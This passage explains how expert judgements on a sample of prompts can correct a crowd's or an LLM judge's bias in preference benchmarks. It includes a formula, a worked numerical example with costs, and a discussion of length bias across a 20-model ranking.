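Experts can also correct a crowd's overall win rate, which doesn't require knowing how reliable each voter is. The idea is to have experts judge a random sample of the prompts that the crowd has judged, measure the difference and adjust the crowd's figure. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a formula of this kind to combine human ratings of translations with automatic scores. For a preference benchmark, it becomes:

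corrected win rate = E + w × (C − S)

E is the experts' win rate for model A on the shared prompts, S is the crowd's on the same prompts, and C is the crowd's on all the others. The weight w sets how much the estimate relies on the crowd. If w is fixed in advance, the estimate has no systematic error relative to the experts' preferences, even if the crowd is badly biased.

Suppose the crowd judges 10,000 prompts, with one vote on each, and experts judge 1,000 of the same prompts. The crowd prefers A on 54% of the shared prompts and 53% of the rest. The experts prefer A on 51% of the shared prompts, so the crowd's measured lean toward A, relative to the experts, is 3 points. If experts are right 90% of the time, crowd voters are right 75% of the time and the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, an expert and a crowd voter agree on 70% of prompts, which gives a correlation of 0.4.

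| Estimate of A's win rate | Result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd only | 53.1% | ±1.0, not counting the lean |
| Experts only | 51.0% | ±3.1 |
| Crowd, minus the whole measured lean (w = 1) | 50.0% | ±3.5 |
| Combined with the best weight (w = 0.36) | 50.6% | ±2.9 |

Simply subtracting the lean gives a less precise answer than ignoring the crowd, because the lean is itself an estimate from 1,000 prompts. Giving the crowd votes the best weight raises the precision slightly, from that of 1,000 expert judgements to that of about 1,170. The 10,000 crowd votes therefore add as much precision as 170 expert judgements, or about 60 votes for each judgement. When the goal is to remove the lean, the crowd votes are the more expensive option, at $2,000 compared with about $680 for the extra expert judgements.

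Whether mixing crowd votes with expert judgements saves money depends on the correlation between the two groups' ratings. Gao and colleagues show that plentiful cheap scores reduce the number of human judgements needed by a share roughly equal to the squared correlation. Here the correlation is 0.4, so the reduction is about 16%. If the crowd and the experts agreed on 90% of prompts, the correlation would be 0.8 and the same votes would replace about 1,360 expert judgements, worth $5,400. A site that gets its votes for free could benefit even at a correlation of 0.4.

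An LLM judge can take the crowd's place, with similar limits. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested such corrections on samples of 100 to 500 comparisons with human labels and 1,000 or 2,000 without. The standard method was only slightly better than using the human labels alone, because the LLM's preferences matched people's so weakly. A version that looked for the kinds of comparison on which the LLM and people agreed did much better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using it helps no more than doubling the number of expert labels would.

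These formulas usually assume that earlier votes don't affect which models or prompts come next. A site breaks that assumption if it pairs models with similar rankings more often, based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for rankings built from votes collected this way.

Expert judgements are more useful when the same crowd bias affects many models. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models and its crowd favours long answers. Experts judge 2,000 pairs drawn from the whole ranking. The crowd chooses the longer answer 56% of the time and the experts 52%, so the crowd's excess preference for length is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4. Since this excess is 4 of the crowd's 6 points above 50%, the benchmark can reduce the estimated effect of length by two-thirds for every model. Ordinary style control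 would remove the whole effect, including the part that experts think long answers deserve.

At $4 each, those judgements cost $8,000. Measuring every model's shift separately, with 1,000 expert comparisons per model and two models in each comparison, would cost $40,000. The cheaper design corrects only the leans its organisers thought to measure, so a model that invents facts in answers of ordinary length would keep its advantage. It also lets the experts' taste affect all 20 scores, which is a good reason to spread the 2,000 judgements over a hundred experts rather than ten.
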